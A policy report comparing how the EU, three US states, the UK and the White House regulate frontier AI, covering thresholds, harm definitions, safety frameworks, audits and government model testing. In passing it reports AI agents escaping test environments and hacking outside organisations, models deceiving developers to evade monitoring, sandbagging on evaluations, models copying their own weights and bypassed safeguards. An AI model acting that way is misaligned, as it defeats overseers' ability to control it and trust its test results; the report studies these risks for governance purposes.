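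No threshold counts the computation that a finished model uses to serve customers. A model can often solve harder problems with more time to reason or with several copies working together. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities, and the same model can become more dangerous after release without further training.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a developer can work out its legal position before training starts, whereas capability tests come later and their results depend on how hard the testers try. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to favour ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

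Legislators can also revise a threshold, but some laws make this easier than others. California's department can only recommend a change, which the legislature must then pass. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. The Commission can act faster, since it can adjust the EU's thresholds without a new statute and designate a single model immediately. CSIS recommends that American legislators consider a similar power to designate models. Thresholds may also need to rise. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP run for months without serious incidents, the threshold could move up to 10^27.

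Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which developers must examine their models, because the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable ones, but it is a bad way to decide that a model is safe. A model can fall below the compute threshold without ever having been tested, and the American state laws don't require anyone to check it. The EU's power to designate models is a better safeguard in principle, but it helps only if officials notice the models that need checking in time.

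### Which harms count

The rules in the EU and the three states all cover weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control. Loss of control is a fairly recent addition in the US. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first to include it among the state bills CSIS compared, and New York added it only in its final amendments.

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice overlap only partly, even on cyberattacks. SB 53 counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directs each step and uses the model as a skilled assistant, the attack seems to fall outside that part of the definition. The Code also covers models that help people carry out attacks. SB 53 does cover helping a person with weapons, if the help is at expert level.

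| Harm | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Covered | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Covered, including help to human attackers | Covered when the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of human control | Covered | Covered |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without oversight | No category of its own | Covered |
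| Large-scale manipulation of people | Covered | Not covered |
| Wider harm to society or fundamental rights | Covered | Not covered |

The harms to society on the EU's list are much harder to measure than the rest. Investigators can usually establish that a power station has shut down, but they would struggle to show that a model had shifted public opinion, or by how much. The EU included these harms because a model with hundreds of millions of users could do widespread damage without killing anyone. American legislators left them out, which makes the state laws easier to apply. But those laws therefore don't require a developer to consider, for example, whether its model could run a mass disinformation campaign.

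The American laws also set a high bar for the size of the harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, though people often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths". All the harm must come from a single incident, so thousands of small, unrelated thefts by a model would not qualify, even if they cost $2 billion in total.

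Three exclusions narrow the definition further. A developer does not have to count risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity by the federal government. It can also ignore harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Latham & Watkins found the same exclusions in the New York and Illinois laws.

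The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, whether through a model's reach or through its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties. A single death is enough to count as a "serious incident" under the Act. CSIS also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment as serious incidents.

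Comparing California's "50 deaths" with the EU's "one death" exaggerates the gap between their rules, because the two definitions serve different purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers what developers should look for in advance, while the EU's definition of a serious incident covers what they should report afterwards. For reporting, California has a separate definition, the "critical safety incident", with a lower threshold in some cases. A single injury is enough if it results from the loss of control of a model or the theft of its weights. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

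The rules still differ on which harms they cover. If a model gives someone bad medical advice and the person dies, this could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would not be a critical safety incident in California unless the developer had also lost control of the model. The UK has no statutory definition of either kind of incident, so AISI chooses its own priorities within the limits ministers set.

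### Models that never leave the company

CSIS concluded that EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. This broader coverage may not extend to models that a company keeps for its own use. These can be the most capable models, since developers often use a new model themselves before selling it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Some of the most worrying uses, such as having a model design and train its own successor, may take place entirely inside a company.

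SB 53 clearly covers these models. A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. Illinois requires similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In New York, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before its release, because the risk can arise from its "development, storage, use, or deployment", according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

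The AI Act is much less clear. It applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models. For AI systems, it also applies to "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU, but it has no matching trigger for models. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. On a narrow reading, a company could use a very powerful model internally for years without any duties under the Act's chapter on models.

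Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a wider reading in three steps:

1. Employees can do little with a bare model, so the company builds it into a system with an interface and tools.
2. When the company lets its staff in the EU use that system, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.

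The model's provider would then have the usual duties. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading would be odd, because the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but exempt the general-purpose models that pose the greatest danger.

Article 2(6) may also limit the wider reading, because it exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow because Recital 25 treats research aimed at products separately. The EU's chemicals law makes a similar distinction between small, controlled experiments and work on new products. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would count as science, but using a model to improve the company's next commercial release would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy is uncertain, because some pure science is done on a huge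 scale, as at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and discoveries made for their own sake may end up in products.

The argument is weakest where it relies on Recital 97. Recitals can help explain an article but cannot override one, a principle that Pistillo uses against a different recital. Recital 97 also has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim that exception for an internal research assistant. The Commission could answer that a model that builds the company's next product is essential to that product. Pistillo's case is plausible, but a court could reasonably reject it.

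Even on the narrow reading, the Act covers some work before release, because providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Once a company sells a model in the EU, the AI Office can therefore ask how it managed the risks beforehand. The two readings differ most over models that the company never sells.

The dispute became practical in October 2026, when the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests. Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers argued that the research exemption put testing outside the Act (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations,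 according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies.

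## Safety plans, risk assessments and audits by developers

Regulators who disagree about which models and harms to cover mostly agree that a developer should write a safety framework, test its models for severe risks, reduce the risks it finds, and disclose at least some of this work. They disagree much more about whether anyone else should check the work.

### The EU's Code, step by step

The AI Act sets out developers' duties for systemic-risk models only in broad terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail in its chapter on safety and security.

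The company first writes its framework, which describes how it will assess risks, what would make a risk acceptable, which safeguards it would add as its models improve, and who is responsible for each part. The framework also includes when the company expects to build a model that reaches the next level of risk. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. At least once a year, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have been following it.

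Next, the company identifies the risks. For every systemic-risk model, it must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to privacy or to elections. For each risk it writes scenarios, describing, for example, how a person with no training might use the model to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

The company then evaluates the model. A careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the Code requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it. Testers also have to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They should have access, where appropriate, to a version with few or no safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company then uses the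 results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express this estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers of capability it has defined in advance. For biological weapons, it might set one tier for a model that helps a trained biologist and a higher one for a model that could guide a novice. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The company also needs a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and users may get round its safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company can go ahead. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

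This is the Code's most demanding rule, but the company sets its own tiers. Although it must justify them to the AI Office, lenient tiers could still allow almost any model to pass.

Safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse, or giving access to vetted customers first. They have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them.

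The Code also requires companies to protect a model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. The company must plan for disloyal insiders, including AI models that might try to copy their own weights, and for attacks by groups at least as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code exempts models from these requirements if they are weaker than one that anybody can already download.

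Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can judge the results themselves. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

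The report is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Officials may therefore see the full argument for a model's safety only after people have started using it. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

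A company that refuses to sign still has duties under the Act. The 21 signatories do not necessarily all follow the steps above, because the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. Its chairs assumed when writing it that there would be about five to 15 such providers.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template.

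Each law requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework. In the words of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duty to comply makes a company's own promises legally binding. If its framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway breaks the law.

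The contents resemble those of an EU framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights, incident response plans, and a risk review before a model's release or significant internal use. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Much of this can go in the "system cards" that companies already publish with new models.

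None of the three laws contains the Code's rule against going ahead when the risk is unacceptable. An early version of New York's bill did, but CSIS notes that legislators removed it. A company is bound only by the limits it chooses, and the laws allow it to loosen them. In Illinois, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). This publicity may make a company hesitate to loosen its limits.

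Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an outside audit every year. The auditor must be independent and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, explains each failure, and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, so nobody yet knows how strict the auditors will be.

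### An audit is not an evaluation

Illinois's auditors will mainly examine the company, whereas the outside evaluators under the EU's Code test the model. An audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but may not reveal that the test was too easy, so a company that follows a weak framework could well pass.

The Code requires outside evaluation as well as the company's own, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than an existing model that counts as safe, so it should rarely help a company whose new model is its best yet. The second is for a company that has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. It may then proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception weakens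 the rule more if there are few qualified evaluators or the company doesn't look hard for one.

Legislators have repeatedly changed their minds about requiring outside checks. According to CSIS, New York's original bill required them, but the final law does not. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. On this point, both states now require companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and a pending Michigan bill also includes one. In Europe, companies complained that the Code's rule on outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act, which allows a provider to do its own testing. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who helped lead the drafting of the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

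CSIS also warns that the possible penalties for auditors in Illinois may deter small groups of independent researchers from doing audits. If only a few large firms are willing to do them, developers will have fewer auditors to choose from, and the audits may be worse.

### Pledges in Washington and London

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls xAI and later reports call SpaceX. Each agreed to four layers of control:

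1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
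4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this work.

The accord is voluntary, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

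At first it had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
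| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start before there is much to audit, since the companies have an extra month to set the standards for their controls. Even so, the accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. It also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code.

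Britain has relied on pledges for longer. In 2024 a new UK government promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, building on the companies' pledges at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but Parliament has not passed such a law. A developer could therefore abandon its safety framework, and break its promise to British ministers, without violating any British statute on AI.

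| | EU Code | California and New York | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Internal controls and standards |
| Who receives it | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary | The public, with redactions allowed | The public, with redactions allowed | No duty to publish |
| Must hold back if risk is unacceptable | Yes | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it | No |
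| Outside check | Evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Optional, but companies must disclose any use | Yearly audit of the company, from 2028 | Auditor or evaluator of the controls |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Statutes | Statute | None |

### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared nine documents on frontier models: the three state laws, California's vetoed SB 1047, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the companies' Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found four duties in all of them. Developers have to adopt a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take measures to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, at least in redacted or summarised form.

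Most of the nine also require companies to protect their models against theft, though Anthropic's proposal does not. Nearly as many protect employees who report dangers. The Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act do not, although the original version of the act did.

The nine frameworks do agree, but this is a little less significant than their number suggests, because only three are statutes and none is a British government document. Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence the debate over the state bills, so some resemblance was intended. The EU's duty to publish is also weaker than CSIS's summary implies. Under the Code, developers give officials nearly everything and publish a summary where needed, while the US state laws rely much more on public disclosure.

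### Why the rules are so alike

One possible explanation is the "Brussels effect", a term from the law professor Anu Bradford. The EU is a large market with strict rules, so global companies may find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to run separate systems. Other governments may then adopt similar laws. When the Code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might shape global expectations for frontier AI.

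CSIS rejects this explanation for the texts it compared, arguing that the same people shaped them at the same time. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The US also influenced the EU, since Biden's 2023 order gave EU negotiators a benchmark for their own compute threshold.

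The differences between the texts support CSIS. The three state laws include neither the duty to assess manipulation nor the rule against going ahead with unacceptable risks. One would expect to find some of these distinctively European features if American legislators had been copying Brussels. The state laws resemble one another much more closely than they resemble the Code, and CSIS thinks the final version of SB 53 became the model for the others.

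Company practice probably came before much of the law. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with what leading companies had already promised or done, and CSIS reports that the paper found a great deal of overlap. The Code is largely a stricter, written version of what the more careful companies already did.

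The Brussels effect could still influence how companies behave. A developer that has tested a model thoroughly for the AI Office has little reason to test it less thoroughly for California. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about the American states, predicting that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. In that case, Illinois's audit requirement might become a national standard without any action by Congress. This remains a prediction, because a company can comply with Illinois's law without offering an audit of anything the law does not cover.

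### Do companies grade themselves?

If the shared duties come largely from company practice, they may also go no further than companies are willing to go. CSIS concedes that the most widely accepted measures are the minimum on which everyone could agree. The developer writes the plan, sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed.

Developers scored poorly in the 2025 ratings that CSIS collected. In the AI Safety Index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A tracker of the Seoul commitments graded Anthropic B– and the other leading laboratories C or worse. SaferAI's highest score for risk management was 34 per cent. Campaigners for stricter rules produced some of these ratings, all of which predate the state laws. Raters also rely heavily on what companies publish,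 so they may miss good unpublished work.

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Two of the three had signed the Code. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. These events suggest that a company can have a framework and still fail to control a model during the tests meant to establish whether it is safe, though they do not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke its own framework.

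There is also evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, and did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS regards this decision as consistent with the Seoul commitments, but points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to make it and that a competitor might have chosen differently.

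Defenders of the disclosure laws can reply that publication prepares the way for stricter rules. Outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps its promises until it has written them down. Less than ten months after SB 53 became law, Illinois adopted California's duties and added an audit. Cooley sees this as a possible next phase of regulation, in which companies have to demonstrate that their safety processes work. The Code can also become stricter without being amended. It requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which it defines as going beyond the best practice common among developers, so older tests should stop meeting the requirement as methods improve.

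That reply is persuasive only if someone has the skill and authority to check. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, told EU leaders that the most demanding duties still relied on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Code's chairs had already called, on the day it appeared, for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to recruit technical experts the way Britain's AISI had, with higher pay and much faster hiring.

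## Testing of models by government institutes

A government can check a developer's safety claims by running its own tests on the model. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test models with the developers' agreement. The EU's AI Office has had the legal power to test models since 2 August 2026, though it has far less experience of doing so.

### How a test works

The institute first needs access to the model. If the model is on sale, testers can use it as customers do. For an unreleased model, the developer usually opens a private connection to its own servers, so the testers can question the model without holding its weights. Ideally they get two versions, one with the safeguards used in the public release and one with those safeguards reduced or removed. They need the second because, when a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they can't tell whether it could have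 done so.

Testers mainly look at four things:

- dangerous knowledge: they ask expert questions in biology or chemistry, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare the answers with those of specialists
- cyber skill: the model tries to break into practice computer systems that the testers have built
- autonomy: the model attempts long tasks, such as a piece of AI research or copying itself to another machine, and testers record how far it gets without help
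- strength of safeguards: testers try to trick the customer version into giving forbidden answers, and note how much effort this takes

What a test finds depends heavily on how much effort the testers put in. If a model succeeds at an attack in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). A patient criminal can make hundreds of attempts, so an institute that gets a model for only a few days may underestimate what the model can do.

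Companies don't need approval from any of the three bodies before releasing a model. AISI reports problems to the developer, which decides what to do about them. CAISI also shares what it learns with other US agencies. The AI Office can go further and request corrective measures after an evaluation.

### Access by agreement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the UK's AISI the power to make a company hand over a model. The institute nevertheless tested most leading companies' models before release for nearly three years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests.

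The institute is large for its kind, with over a hundred technical staff, according to Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. It grew from a taskforce that started with £100 million in 2023, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

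The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without a company's permission, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it compared the cyber skills of open and closed models and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This limits what testing before release can achieve, because even if testers persuade a company to restrict access to a dangerous cyber ability, an open model may offer something similar within a year.

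The institute has also published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. In experiments with about 77,000 participants, the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

CAISI has agreements with five companies. The agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

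By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. This helps with questions about topics such as nuclear weapons, where testers may need secret material to judge whether an answer is right.

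### Access by law

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations. One is that a provider's documents leave doubt about whether it complies with the Act. The other is that the office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The procedure has several steps:

1. The office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
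2. It may talk to the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission formally requests access, giving its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. It can ask for the ordinary interface or for deeper access, including source code.
4. The provider must supply the access, and the office's staff or outside experts test the model.

An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, specifies the technical means of access and how experts are selected, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Blocking an evaluation is itself an offence. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) says the Commission can demand an evaluation before a model's release in the EU. That is doubtful as a general rule, since Article 92 creates no approval stage and the Act may not apply to a model that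 a company has not yet put on the market.

The office is also understaffed. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

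The AI Office has begun by requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers began. The office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents after it judged the documents that both companies had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

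Even with access to a model, officials may still depend on the company's judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers make important decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible but leave them to the companies. Hungary has suggested a more intrusive remedy, placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

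| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Companies' consent | Agreements with five companies | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Tests before release | Usual practice, with an interruption in 2026 | Yes, under the agreements | No approval stage; power before release uncertain |
| After a bad result | Tells the developer | Tells the developer and other agencies | Can request corrective measures |

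### Mythos and Washington's response

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The US administration, which had campaigned against AI regulation, then began to consider compulsory checks.

Trump administration officials discussed several versions of a safety review for new AI models. One would have had the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Another was an executive order giving the federal government a formal role in vetting every new model before it went on sale, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process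 in which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS.

The US chose voluntary testing over a compulsory version. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House pulled an earlier order at the last moment, when technology executives had already gathered for the signing. The order that Trump signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but doesn't require it, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance regime.

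Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Pillsbury, a developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme.

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter under export-control law. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from everyone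 else, or at least did not try, so it cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, as DW reported.

The letter gave no detailed reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). If so, officials used a trade law to stop a product because of a safety fault, ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. They first allowed release to some trusted partners. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back.

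The directive lasted 18 days, but it changed what "voluntary" cooperation with the government meant in practice. In late June, before the order's scheme existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* concluded that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed very voluntary.

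The scheme dates from August, but the public knows little about it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that officials met technology companies on 4 August to settle a review process that would apply only to closed models. Later that month, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had announced its evaluation framework and decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot say what would make officials object to a model. The exemption for open models is also awkward, because AISI found that they trail closed models by only a few months on cyber skills.

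The administration also became involved in choosing who gets early access to models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their restricted-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### Seventeen days without access in Britain

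In September this control affected AISI. Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first.

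Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the Claude launch was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the *Telegraph*'s report of 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government. Access had returned 17 days after Politico's story. By then customers were already using some of the models, so for those the institute had missed the period when its findings are most useful.

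### Joint tests and the international network

The September episode was a sharp change from how the two institutes had started. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would share methods, consider exchanging staff and carry out at least one joint test. Late that year the institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyber skills and software development. For Claude, they also covered the safeguards, which testers got round in most cases.

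Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name, too, no longer includes "safety". Its members have run joint exercises to check whether they get the same results when testing the same model, including tests of agents in several languages. These exercises improve testing methods, but they don't give any member access to another country's unreleased models.

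The AI Office represents the EU in the network, which gives it a common forum with AISI and CAISI. The EU and the United States also announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the American institute in April 2024. Shared software may matter as much as any of these agreements, because two institutes that run the same test in the same way can compare results without sharing confidential information. AISI distributes Inspect, its program for running evaluations, for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere.

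### Consent or compulsion

The argument for voluntary access is that companies give more to a partner than to an inspector. CAISI receives unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and its testers can ask the developer's engineers for help. An official using Article 92 has to state a purpose and a deadline, and the company's lawyers can limit their answer to what was requested. Voluntary testing also started years earlier, with AISI examining unreleased models before the EU's powers took effect.

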